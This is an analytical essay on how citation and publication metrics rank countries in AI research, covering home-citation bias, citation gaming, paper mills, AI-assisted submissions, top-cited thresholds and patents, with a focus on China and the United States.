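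Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has measured how many citations to the most-cited 10% of papers in each field come from the paper's own country. According to Science Japan's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025), this share rose from 41% to 67% for China in ten years and fell from 33% to 23% for the United States. The figure of 62% for China that often appears in the press is for papers from 2020 to 2022, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese researchers more likely to cite each other compared with global peers* (2024). None of these shares is adjusted for the number of papers China publishes.

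The 67% average hides a large group of highly cited Chinese papers that get few of their citations from abroad. In 2001–2003 the typical highly cited Chinese paper got 30% to 40% of its citations from home, much like the typical American one. By 2021–2023 the most common range for China was 80% to 90%, and 40% of its highly cited papers got at least 80% of their citations from home. Science Japan's *Japan drops to 13th place in a ranking of the top 10%* (2023) links the high home share to a Chinese evaluation system that rewarded papers and citations in one index. The government announced changes to that system in 2020, but their effects will take years to appear.

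Whether to discount citations from a country's own researchers depends on what the total is supposed to measure. They distort a measure of international recognition, but there is less reason to remove them from a measure of what a country can build. A Chinese laboratory that improves its models with a method from a Chinese university gains as much as it would from an American method, whether or not researchers abroad have read the paper.

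### Foreign researchers who do not cite Chinese work

Home bias is a share, so it can rise because home researchers cite their country's papers too much or because foreign researchers cite them too little. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found evidence of the second cause in an earlier study of chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2023).

Chemistry is a hard test for the idea of a citation discount, because China has long excelled at it. Across the field, American papers cited articles from Chinese groups 0.94 times each on average, and articles from other foreign groups 1.92 times. The Chinese articles were newer, and adjusting for age and journal cuts the gap from about half to about a quarter.

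The economists then focused on 751 leading chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. They paired articles by the Chinese chemists with articles by the others from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and, after the home-bias correction, similar numbers of citations outside the United States. For each article, they used an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and keywords to find later American papers on closely related subjects, then checked which of them cited it. The American papers were 28% less likely to cite the Chinese article than the one it was paired with.

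Several details suggest that unfamiliarity, rather than prejudice against Chinese people, causes the discount. It halved for chemists in China who had trained in the United States. It vanished when the American authors had Chinese names, and it did not affect researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China. No other leading chemistry nation faced a discount. The economists conclude that China's home bias partly reflects missing foreign citations.

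Their later paper on rankings does not adjust for those missing citations, and the effect could be large. Suppose that every foreign country under-cited all Chinese science by 28%, an extreme assumption because the estimate covers one field and one citing country. Without that under-citation, China's 7.2 million foreign citations would have been about 10 million. Its home share would be 49% instead of 57.2%, and its home bias would be 34 points, still the largest in the comparison. But its corrected total would be about 13 million, close to the United Kingdom's, and China would again be competing for second place.

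*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds signs of the discount outside chemistry. It models citations between cities in 95 countries from 2000 to 2022, allowing for distance and for how much each city publishes. Chinese papers show a strong tendency to cite American work, but American papers show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. Other countries' preference for Chinese research rose over the period but remained negative, and the pattern held across broad disciplines.

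Wu and colleagues took their 39 million papers from OpenAlex, whose Chinese papers from 2003 to 2011 were mostly written in Chinese, so foreign researchers could not be expected to cite them. Unless the team removed these papers when cleaning the data, the early under-citation looks worse than it was, and some of the later improvement may come from these papers dropping out of the data. The chemistry study does not have this problem because it used only well-established journals.

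### Home citation within AI

None of these studies isolates AI, and the figures in *Paper tiger?* are a poor guide to it. They cover all of science and come from journals, while AI researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The figures also end in 2021, before the surge of papers on generative AI.

There is little direct evidence on home citation in AI. Only one study, a few pages long, seems to have measured it between the United States and China at a leading conference. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) started with 9,460 NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. They looked up the authors' institutions in AMiner, a Chinese database, and dropped the 43% of papers for which it had no authors. They then removed papers from multinational companies' laboratories, which seldom state where an author works, and papers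 with authors in more than one region. That left 1,792 papers, 60% American, 34% Chinese and the rest European.

Chinese papers received 9% of the citations from the American papers, and American papers received 34% of the citations from the Chinese ones. Zhao and colleagues compare these figures with each country's share of the sample and conclude that each country under-cites the other. The comparison is unreliable because NeurIPS papers also cite older work from other venues. By the same standard, both countries also under-cite themselves, since 21% of the citations from Chinese papers went to Chinese papers and 41% of those from American papers went to American ones.

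It is safer to compare how Chinese and American papers cite the same body of work. Chinese work receives 21% of the citations in Chinese papers and 9% of those in American papers, a ratio of 2.3. American work receives 41% of the citations in American papers and 34% of those in Chinese papers, a ratio of 1.2. Each country's work gets a larger share of citations at home, and the gap is larger for Chinese work, but these figures cannot show whether Chinese authors over-cite it or American authors neglect it. American papers also cite European work more often than Chinese work, although the sample has about six Chinese papers for every European one.

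Zhao and colleagues think that differences in research interests explain part of the divide. Tracking many people in a video is widely studied in China, while concerns about surveillance have led many North American researchers to avoid it. But they also cite Deep Forests, an alternative to neural networks from Nanjing University, which had more than 600 citations, mostly from China, even though the method isn't specific to any country.

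The sample is badly skewed toward Chinese institutions. They wrote 34% of the papers Zhao and colleagues kept, but only 17.5% of all NeurIPS papers in 2021 and a smaller share before that. Excluding companies is an even bigger problem for judging frontier capability, because laboratories such as Google's and Alibaba's employ many of the researchers who build the leading models.

Two other studies address the subject indirectly. *Beyond Content* (2025) examines 17,942 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and finds that authors who are central in co-author networks receive more citations. It does not consider countries, but if researchers mostly collaborate with compatriots, such networks would produce home citations even if no one preferred work from their own country. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026), whose subject is gender, compares the real citation network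 with a randomly drawn one. Papers in the real network tend to cite work from the same country, a pattern that disappears in the random one.

*被引用数Top10％論文の指標としての特性とその位置づけの変化*, a 2024 conference paper in Japanese by Murakami and Igami of NISTEP, counts highly cited Chinese papers that got at least 80% of their citations from within China. In 2020–2022, such papers made up 11.3% of the world's highly cited papers in computer science as a whole, compared with 23.1% in materials science and 3.0% in clinical medicine. Computer science therefore has a substantial group of papers that are prominent mainly within China, though a smaller one than in the fields where China is strongest.

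Correcting a ranking of AI citations would require each country's home share within AI, and nobody seems to have published those figures. Applying China's 42.3 points from all of science would be a guess. The correction would probably lower China's citation count relative to other countries', since China has the largest home bias of any country in computer science journals. But we don't know by how much, or how many citations foreign AI researchers have failed to give.

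## Gaming of publication and citation measures

Gaming is any practice that raises an indicator without improving what it is meant to measure. Citing a colleague as a favour, for example, raises a country's citation total without improving its research. Four kinds of gaming could affect national AI rankings, and they raise different indicators.

Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated or very poor papers, or places on their author lists. A bought paper adds to the paper count of the buyer's country once a database indexes it, and its references add to the citation counts of the countries it cites. Citation trading, in which researchers agree to cite each other, raises the citation total but not the paper count. If the traders all work in one country, it also raises that country's home bias.

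Universities can also buy affiliations by paying foreign scientists to name them as an employer. This creates no new papers, but under full counting the university's country gains a whole credit for each of the scientist's papers. The country where the scientist really works loses nothing under full counting, but loses part of its credit under fractional counting. Finally, researchers can mass-produce weak but genuine papers, for example by splitting one project into several papers. This raises the paper count as much as buying papers does, but it may break no rules.

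### Citation thresholds in Italy

It is hard to show that incentives cause gaming, because countries often introduce rewards while their research is growing for other reasons. Italy's 2010 university reform comes closest to an experiment. It required scientists to earn a national qualification before becoming professors, and a government agency set thresholds for their number of articles, their citations, and their h-index (the largest number *h* for which a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each). Candidates normally had to pass two of the three. The first thresholds were the medians for professors who already held the rank the candidate sought. Citations from a candidate's own papers counted.

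Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, compared Italy with ten other rich countries from 2000 to 2016. The share of a country's citations that come from within the country depends on its size and on how much it collaborates abroad, so they looked for sudden changes instead of high levels. Until 2009, Italy's share moved in parallel with those of Britain, France and Germany. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 percentage points, to 30.7%, while the other ten countries' shares rose by an average of 3.6 points. Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields, including computer science.

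The rise began slightly before the thresholds came into force, but this is consistent with the theory because the data record each citation under the cited paper's publication year. A citation made in 2012 usually goes to a paper from a few years earlier.

Baccini and colleagues considered two explanations other than gaming for the rise in Italy's home share. More international collaboration would raise this share under their counting rule, but Italy's did not grow unusually fast. Italian researchers could also have moved to topics that mainly Italians study, but this seems unlikely because it would have had to happen in most fields at once, and only in Italy.

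National totals cannot show who traded citations with whom. Baccini and colleagues cite evidence closer to the individual level from Seeber and colleagues, who found that, in four research areas, Italian scientists who still needed to pass the thresholds cited themselves significantly more after 2010. The evidence is therefore stronger for self-citation than for organised trading.

The effect on Italy's total was modest. If its home share had risen only as much as the average of the other ten countries, it would have been 26.0% in 2016 instead of 30.7%. Closing that gap takes enough extra home citations to raise the national total by about 7%. That could lift a country past a close rival but would not change the broad order of a world ranking.

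### Cash for papers in China

Chinese universities paid researchers for publishing papers. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) draws on 168 policy documents from 100 universities and reports rewards of $30 to $165,000 for a paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science. The average reward had been rising for ten years.

These payments were part of a wider system, which *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) traces back to Nanjing University in the 1990s. Nanjing was the first to judge its researchers by papers in the Science Citation Index, part of Web of Science, and it then topped China's university rankings. Others copied it, and such papers became a requirement for doctorates, jobs, promotions and grants. Many Chinese scholars thought this fairer than peer review, which they believed depended on seniority and personal relationships.

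The cash rewards gave researchers in China a strong reason to publish more, but it is unclear how many extra papers they caused because China's research spending was also growing. The rewards applied to journal papers, so they probably increased China's total count more than its presence at conferences such as NeurIPS.

In February 2020, China's government banned cash bonuses for publishing papers, after public anger at news that scientists had described human transmission of the new coronavirus in an American journal before local doctors heard about it. According to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020), the science and education ministries also told institutions not to hire or promote people based only on how many papers or citations they had.

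Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 papers in Web of Science journals in 2020, despite the ban. This is only weak evidence that cash had not been driving output, since authors had probably started most of those papers before the ban. Shu and colleagues also found that some universities had replaced the bonus with points for each paper, which researchers could convert into salary at the end of the year. All 31 provincial-level governments passed on the order, but none proposed an alternative to the old indicators. The education ministry itself kept a large funding programme that used those indicators to select universities.

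As part of the reform, the ministries asked researchers to publish at least a third of their papers in Chinese journals. This could lower China's count in English-language databases even if the country does just as much research. China's share of AI papers with a known country was the same in 2023 and 2024, so the rule has had no visible effect on that share.

### Bought affiliations in Saudi Arabia

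Clarivate, the company that owns Web of Science, publishes a yearly list of Highly Cited Researchers. The Shanghai ranking of universities counts how many people on this list each university has, so a university can raise its rank by adding listed researchers.

Times Higher Education's *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings* describes an early analysis of the list. The University of California system came first, with 179 researchers who named it as their main employer, followed by Harvard with 106. When the analysts also counted secondary affiliations, King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia rose to second place with 163, behind California's 198.

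Some researchers later named a Saudi university as their main employer and put their own university second. *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations*, by the consultancy SIRIS Academic, reports that many of the "secondary" employers on Clarivate's lists from 2014 to 2022 were the real main employers. The Spanish newspaper El País found that some of the researchers had been paid to switch. *Dozens of the world's most cited scientists stop falsely claiming to work*, a summary of its reporting, gives payments of up to €70,000 a year. The summary adds that the number of false Saudi affiliations fell by 76% after the story came out, and that Clarivate excluded 2,000 researchers from its 2024 list for various kinds of misconduct.

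Saudi Arabia now appears to have only about 27 of the 6,868 researchers on the 2025 list. KAUST (2025), a Saudi research university, reported that its 16 listed researchers made up 59% of the national total.

Paying a hundred foreign scientists to list a local affiliation can greatly raise a small country's research standing, but would barely change the American or Chinese total. It also adds little to what the country can build, because the scientists' laboratories and students stay abroad.

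### Paper mills and retractions

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) combined several collections of suspected paper-mill articles into a set of 32,786. The number of such articles has doubled every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubles every 15 years. The researchers acknowledge that part of the growth may come from people looking harder, but they also report a consensus among experts that most mill papers remain undetected.

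Paper mills need help to get their articles published. At the journal PLOS ONE, 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, handled 1.3% of the articles but 30.2% of those that the journal later retracted. Brokers outside the journals also sell publication. In January 2018, an organisation called ARDA listed 14 journals in which it could guarantee a place, and by March 2024 it listed 86. When databases dropped some of its journals, ARDA replaced them with others. One article about roasting hazelnuts appeared in a journal on HIV/AIDS care.

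Paper mills have customers in many countries. Among papers in five of ARDA's journals whose authors' countries Richardson and colleagues could identify, 26.4% came from India, 19.3% from Iraq and 12.2% from Indonesia. Mills advertise openly enough for researchers to track their prices, and *BuyTheBy* (2026) has gathered 18,710 advertisements with 51,812 dated prices. Mills also sell citations, according to *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*.

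China nevertheless accounts for a disproportionate share of retractions. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions by ten publishers since 1997. China accounts for 64.8% of them but only 16.5% of the publishers' papers, and it has the largest share at every publisher. India and the United States come next, far behind.

Retraction rates also depend on how hard a publisher looks for problems. Hindawi, whose new owner Wiley investigated its journals, retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers, compared with four at Elsevier. It is unlikely that bad papers were 80 times as common at Hindawi. A retraction doesn't always mean fraud. IEEE, the engineering society that publishes many computing conferences, gave little or no reason for 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions.

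Of the publishers in the sample, IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) matter most for AI. China-affiliated papers make up 91.6% of IEEE's retractions and 25.9% of its papers. At ACM, 347 of 354 retractions came from two conference proceedings in 2021, nearly all because of compromised peer review. Paper mills or dishonest organisers apparently took over whole events instead of placing single papers.

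Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they treated each of 19,969 IEEE conferences as if it were an editor. They flagged 183 for an unusual number of "tortured phrases", the odd wording that software produces when it paraphrases text to hide plagiarism. At least seven conference series had this problem every year they took place.

These retractions are still few beside national output, at about 0.4% of the Chinese papers from the ten publishers and about 0.6% of those from IEEE. The true share of bad papers must be higher. Richardson and colleagues found 2,213 articles that shared images with one another, and real experiments would not produce shared images. Journals had retracted only about a third of these articles.

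### AI-written papers and the rise in submissions

Language models make it much easier to mass-produce papers. Conference submissions show the effect early, before journals and databases have processed the papers.

AI conferences were already growing before the latest models. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, according to *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026).

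Submissions to ICLR then jumped. The conference had received 19,797 for 2026, according to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* by the forum user root (2025). Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, puts the number for 2027 at 60,000, more than ICLR had received in all its earlier years combined.

Part of this growth could come from new researchers, or from authors resubmitting papers that other conferences had rejected. But the number of trained researchers in a field does not triple in a year, so AI tools are the most likely cause of most of the jump at ICLR. That doesn't make the papers fraudulent or weak, since a researcher who used to need six months for a good paper may now need two.

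Some conference organisers have tried to separate AI-written papers from the rest. The 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS, for papers that argue a point of view, allowed authors to use AI in their research but required people to write most of the text. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would ask for evidence of substantial human involvement in 123 submissions, 12.7% of the total.

Publications tend to grow with submissions. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, about a quarter of those it received. If ICLR accepted the same share of 60,000 submissions, it would publish around 14,700 papers. Rejected papers often appear online as preprints, which a catalogue such as OpenAlex can also count. As more such papers enter the databases, national counts will increasingly measure how heavily a country's researchers use AI to write.

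### How many papers would have to go

One way to judge whether gaming matters is to calculate how much of it a ranking can absorb. Suppose country A has a share $s_A$ of the papers and country B a share $s_B$, and an auditor removes fractions $f_A$ and $f_B$ of them. Country A stays ahead as long as

$$s_A(1-f_A) > s_B(1-f_B).$$

If the auditor removes nothing from country B, the two countries are equal when $f_A = 1 - s_B/s_A$. The table shows this value of $f_A$ for the 2024 shares of AI papers with a known country, and for the citation totals that Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay calculated for leading journals in all sciences, before any correction for home bias.

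| Leader | Rival | Measure | Part of the leader's total that must go for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | United States | AI papers, 2024 | 59% |
| China | Europe | AI papers, 2024 | 38% |
| India | United States | AI papers, 2024 | 3% |
| China | United Kingdom | Citations, 2000–2021 | 18% |

Estimates of the share of fake papers vary widely. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* cites an estimate that 2% of all journal submissions come from paper mills, while some publishers put it at up to one in seven. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* gives a range of 2% to 46%. These figures cover submitted manuscripts, many of which editors reject.

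The highest estimate of fraud in published papers comes from cancer research. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026) describes a screen, published in The BMJ, of 2.65 million cancer papers. A language model trained on retracted mill papers flagged 9.87% as similar to the retracted ones. *The Universal Law* treats this as a conservative lower bound on fraud. That seems unjustified, because the model's accuracy was 0.91 and a good part of the flagged papers could be mistakes.

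Still, as a severe test, suppose that 9.87% of the world's AI papers are fake and that the fakes are spread among countries in proportion to retractions. China would then lose about 18% of its papers, India 6% and the United States 5%. China's share of the original total would fall from 29.2% to 24.0%, still about twice the American share of 11.4%. India would stay just ahead of the United States, with 11.7%, but a slightly different assumption would put the United States ahead.

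Paper mills can't explain China's lead in the number of AI papers. Weak but genuine papers are harder to rule out as an explanation, because there is no agreed line between weak and good. But any strict standard would exclude many American papers too. If it excluded half of them, it would have to exclude about 80% of Chinese papers to eliminate China's lead.

China's second place in citations has a smaller margin. If citation trading had inflated China's total by about 7%, as in Italy, removing the excess would not change the order. Inflation of about 22% would be needed, since removing it would cut the total by 18%. Trading on that scale is at least arithmetically possible, because most citations to Chinese articles come from China. No study has separated the traded citations from the ordinary ones.

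### Selective conferences and the most-cited papers

Some papers at leading AI conferences cite work that does not exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, a company that detects AI-generated text, which scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025. The scan, which people then checked, found 100 such references in 53 papers, each of which had got past three to five expert reviewers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found the same fault in about 300 of 17,842 papers (1.7%) from leading language-processing conferences and their workshops.

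An invented reference does not raise any country's citation count, because the cited paper does not exist. It shows carelessness, probably in using a language model, and the rest of the citing paper may be sound. But these audits show that reviewers do not check everything, so more deliberate deception could also get through.

There is also some evidence of deliberate deception. The 2026 handbook for NeurIPS reviewers mentions a small number of people who bid deceptively in past years. Reviewers bid for the papers they want to assess, so a dishonest group can bid to review one another's work. Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix*, studied seven well-known ACM conferences and found several suspected duplicate papers at one of them, on human-robot interaction. They also treat unequal publication rates among scientists as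 a possible sign of bad incentives, but large and productive laboratories would produce the same inequality.

All of these cases are small, and gaming seems to inflate mainly raw counts. A paper mill's customer usually needs a publication that an employer will accept, which is much easier to get in an obscure journal or conference than at NeurIPS.

It is even harder to fake a place among the most-cited papers. If 40 researchers each agreed to cite the same partner's paper in three of their next articles, the paper would gain 120 citations. That might make it look distinguished in a small subfield, but it would not come close to the GPT-4 technical report, which researchers around the world cite. Trading citations could matter more under a looser standard, such as the most-cited 10% of a field. Murakami and Igami found highly cited Chinese computer science papers whose citations were mostly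 domestic, and some of these papers may owe their place to traded citations.

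## Top-cited papers and other quality adjustments

Analysts who distrust raw totals often count only the most-cited papers, because few papers that were bought or boosted by traded citations rank that high. They can also compare each paper with others from its field and year, count only papers from selective conferences, or rely on expert judgement. Most of these adjustments narrow China's lead over the United States in AI papers, and the strictest ones reverse it.

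### Adjusting for field and year

Thirty citations may be ordinary for a paper in cell biology and exceptional for one in mathematics, where reference lists are shorter. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations. Field normalisation corrects for both by dividing a paper's citations $c$ by the average for papers of the same field $f$ and year $y$:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{c}{\bar{c}_{f,y}}.$$

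A biology paper with 30 citations in a field where the average is 20 scores 1.5. A mathematics paper with 12 citations in a field where the average is 4 scores 3, so it ranks higher.

The US National Science Board used normalised citation scores in 2020 to identify the world's top 1% of papers. Its chart, which ended in 2016, showed the United States well ahead of China. Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff (2022), in *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications*, left out the normalisation and got a different result for 2019. They ranked all 2,041,287 articles, reviews and letters in Web of Science from that year by citations up to March 2021. A paper needed 38 citations to reach the top 1%.

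| Country or region | Papers, 2019 | Papers in the world's top 1% | Share of own papers in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 504,695 | 8,422 | 1.67% |
| United States | 492,448 | 7,959 | 1.62% |
| EU (27 countries) | 536,932 | 6,074 | 1.13% |

A country with an average record would have 1% of its papers among the most-cited 1%. China's lead over the United States was not statistically significant, but the American lead in earlier years had been.

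Some of the difference from the Board's chart comes only from the dates, since the United States was also ahead in 2016 by Wagner and colleagues' own method. But they attribute most of it to normalisation, which they object to for two reasons. Databases usually assign a paper to a field by its journal, but a journal such as *Nature* publishes work from many fields. Averages also describe citations poorly, because a few papers receive a large share of the total.

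The objection to averages is easily met by comparing each paper with the top 1% or 10% of its own field. The misplaced papers are a harder problem. But leaving out normalisation favours fields where authors cite a lot, as David Campbell of the research analytics firm Science-Metrix pointed out to Wagner and colleagues. That could easily affect this comparison. American research leans towards the life sciences and Chinese research towards the applied physical sciences, according to Noahpinion's *Is the West falling behind in science*. Wagner and colleagues reply that analysts can break the total down by field afterwards. In their own breakdown, the United States was ahead in biomedical fields such as virology, and China was ahead in business and finance.

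Newer figures make the dispute less important. China Daily reports that, as of August 2025, China had 76,271 papers from the past decade among the 1% most cited in their fields, 11 fewer than the United States. If the United States was well ahead at the start of that decade, China must have led in the later years.

### How the threshold changes the ranking

A country's record among top papers can mean its share of the world's top papers or the proportion of its own papers that reach the top, and the two measures can give opposite rankings. The *Research Almanac* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, updated in August 2026, provides figures for both. It covers English-language AI papers from 2019 to 2024 and gives one credit to each country represented on a paper. It defines "top-cited" papers as the 10% of each year's papers with the most citations.

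| Country | Share of all AI papers | Share of top-cited 10% | Proportion of own papers in the top-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25% | 33% | 13.0% |
| United States | 14% | 24% | 16.4% |
| India | 10% | 6% | 6.1% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 8% | 18.2% |

China has the most top-cited papers, but an American paper is more likely than a Chinese one to be top-cited, and a British paper is more likely still. A country's share of the world's top-cited papers seems a better guide to what it can build than the proportion of its own papers that are top-cited. A laboratory needs enough excellent researchers, however many mediocre papers other people in the country publish. India rivals the United States in the number of AI papers but has far fewer top-cited ones.

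American papers also do better within the top 10%. They average 152.6 citations each, compared with 114.8 for the Chinese ones in ETO's data. One would therefore expect a stricter threshold to favour the United States, and Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 show that it does:

| Measure for 2024 | China | United States | China's figure divided by the American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
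| Share of AI citations | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |

The top 100 includes only about one paper in every 2,600. The American lead in this group is shrinking. The United States had 64 of the 100 most-cited papers for 2021, 58 for 2022, 50 for 2023 and 46 for 2024. China had 33, 34, 34 and 41 in the same years.

Most of the American decline came while China's count was flat, so Chinese papers did not simply replace American ones. American companies' withdrawal from publishing probably explains part of the decline. China's gain came almost entirely in the 2024 list, which is the most recent and so the most likely to change, and a few changes among 100 papers could widen or close a gap of five.

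Stanford HAI uses full counting, so the ten countries in its chart have 155 credits in total for the 100 papers of 2024. It also lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. Some of these must also have authors in mainland China, but if at least six do not, counting Hong Kong as part of China would put China ahead of the United States.

Joint papers make up a larger share of top-cited papers than of papers overall. Wagner and colleagues looked at 2019 papers from all sciences with authors in the United States, China or the EU. The proportion in the top 1% was almost twice as high for papers involving two of the three as for papers involving only one, and it doubled again for papers involving all three. Giving every country full credit for a joint paper therefore raises the top-cited totals of countries that collaborate a lot.

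### Selective conferences and expert judgement

Counting papers at selective conferences avoids the wait for citations, because reviewers have judged each paper before it appears. Studies that use NeurIPS author lists to locate leading researchers rely on the same screening.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre that runs ETO, compared China and the United States at 13 leading AI conferences. China's share of the papers rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. Over the same years, China went from having half as many papers as the United States in the top 5% by citations to having the same number. In 2019, China therefore matched the United States in highly cited papers but had only about three fifths of its share of conference papers.

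Citations from within China may explain some of this difference. Chinese papers in the top 5% received only 35% of their citations from outside China, whereas conference reviewers assess a paper without waiting to see who cites it. But the conferences were mostly Western in origin, and authors in China may have submitted good work elsewhere.

CSET also examined the topics of the successful papers. China had a disproportionate share of the leading work on computer vision and on uses of AI in surveillance and industry. The American share was unusually large in new deep learning methods, such as transformers and deep reinforcement learning, and in AI ethics and safety. Transformers and reinforcement learning later became central to today's general-purpose models, so a count that treats all these papers as equal probably understated the American position in 2019, though nobody could have seen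 this from the count at the time.

In 2019, collaborations between the United States and China made up about 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers, and these papers were counted in both totals.

Best-paper awards reflect expert judgement more directly. *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, a 2019 analysis by Cady and Etzioni for the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, found the United States firmly ahead on awards, although Chinese authors had won at leading conferences in 2012 and 2017. It describes the committees' choices as somewhat idiosyncratic. There are also too few awards to compare countries each year, since one committee's taste can change the result.

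### The Australian technology tracker

The best-known ranking built on top-cited papers is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. For each technology, it ranks countries by their share of the most-cited 10% of papers over five years. The first edition, ASPI (2023), ranked China first in 37 of 44 technologies. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), published on the institute's commentary site, reported 66 of 74, and The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026) reported 69 of 74 for papers from 2021 to 2025. One of the three new Chinese leads is in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots.

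The institute also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. The risk is high if the leading country has more than three times as many top-cited papers as the next one and at least eight of the ten leading institutions. China now has this rating in 41 technologies, including machine learning, and it received the rating for generative AI in the 2025 update.

The Strategist states that the tracker measures the intensity of a country's research, not its current technological level, though the results are easy to misread as a ranking of the technologies themselves. The institute treats research as a lead indicator of future capability, and critics have focused on that inference.

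Xiaoying You (2025) reported several objections to the tracker in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a news article in *Nature*. David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit, pointed to advanced aircraft engines. China ranks first in engine research, but its engines have yet to match the best American and European ones for performance, reliability or durability. Steven Hai, a political economist at Xi'an Jiaotong–Liverpool University, thinks the tracker measures academic momentum well but cannot capture a country's overall ability to innovate. Wang Yanbo of the University of Hong Kong said the method may favour countries with many researchers, who tend to cite their compatriots.

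In *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, Zhang argues that other ways of analysing citations, such as looking at which papers researchers cite together, put the United States well ahead in many fields. She also stresses that industrial innovation builds up slowly inside companies, and that Western companies protect established industries such as semiconductors with dense sets of patents.

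Generative AI is a harder test of the tracker than aircraft engines are, because the field is new and China had no old industry to catch up with. By the institute's measure, China has more than three times as many top-cited papers on generative AI as any other country, but American companies make the strongest generative models. Top-cited papers therefore do not measure current capability.

The lead-indicator argument passes this test only because it allows for a delay, and neither update specifies its length. The 2025 update describes an often overwhelming American lead in research during the first decade of the century. The strength of today's American models would therefore fit a delay of ten years or more, but it would fit equally well if chips and money had mattered more than papers.

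The tracker's own results also look different when it counts people. The 2025 update uses profiles in ORCID, a registry of researchers, to trace the people who wrote the most-cited papers, and finds that the United States employs more of them than any other country.

### A forecast from 2019

Cady and Etzioni analysed more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018 and found that China already published more AI papers than the United States. They wrote that, if trends continued, China was "poised to overtake" the United States in the most-cited 50% of papers in 2019, the most-cited 10% in 2020 and the most-cited 1% by 2025.

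The last two dates came from straight lines fitted to the previous five years. In 2018 the American share of the top 10% was 29% and the Chinese share was 26.5%, a gap small enough that the lines met in early 2020. For the top 1% the lines met in 2025, which meant projecting five years of data seven years ahead.

Cady and Etzioni used rough rules to assign papers to countries. They counted institutions with .com or .edu websites as American, and those with .cn or .hk websites or certain Chinese place names in their titles as Chinese. This misclassified Alibaba, whose website ends in .com, but the effect was probably small because fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had any .com affiliation. They also counted papers written in Simplified Chinese as Chinese. A count limited to English papers would leave these out.

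The forecast that China would pass the United States in the most-cited half of AI papers very probably came true, though nobody seems to have published a count. CSET found the two countries level in the top 5% in 2019, and China generally does better when the threshold is looser.

The forecast for the top 10% was right, and its date was about right. China leads the United States by 33% to 24% in ETO's data for 2019 to 2024. These data pool six years, so they don't show when China overtook the United States, but the tie in the top 5% in 2019 suggests that it happened in 2020 or a little earlier. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, finds China ahead in papers from 2022, the latest year in his chart. His source, OpenAlex, compares each paper only with AI papers of the same type and year, and he waits three years for citations to accumulate. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis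 of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, which also uses OpenAlex, finds that China has recently taken the lead in high-impact AI papers.

The forecast for the top 1% is much harder to check, because papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations and the original database, the Microsoft Academic Graph, no longer exists. Its disappearance may also have ended an attempt to follow the same trend. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) asked people to predict the ratio of Chinese to American top-1% papers over the next three years. The question drew on that database and two others, and an administrator voided it in January 2022 because the data would not be available from that year on.

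The top 1% of AI papers from 2024 would be about 2,600 papers. That is far more than the top 100, where the United States still leads narrowly, and far fewer than the top 10%, where China has 1.4 times as many papers as the United States. A simple interpolation between the two ratios puts China slightly ahead at 1%, which agrees with the forecast. This is weak evidence, though, because it combines two databases that define AI differently.

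Cady and Etzioni forecast citations well, at least for the thresholds that can be checked, but China has not so far overtaken the United States in the best models.

### Patents

Patents show the same contrast between quantity and influence. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and the United States received 12.1%. But American patents account for 51.9% of forward citations (citations from later patents), and Chinese patents account for 29.8%.

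These figures exaggerate the contrast because they cover different periods. The share of grants is for 2024 alone, while the citations are to patents granted from 2010 to 2024. The United States had 42.8% of grants in 2015, when China had less than half its present share of grants, and older patents have had more time to collect citations.

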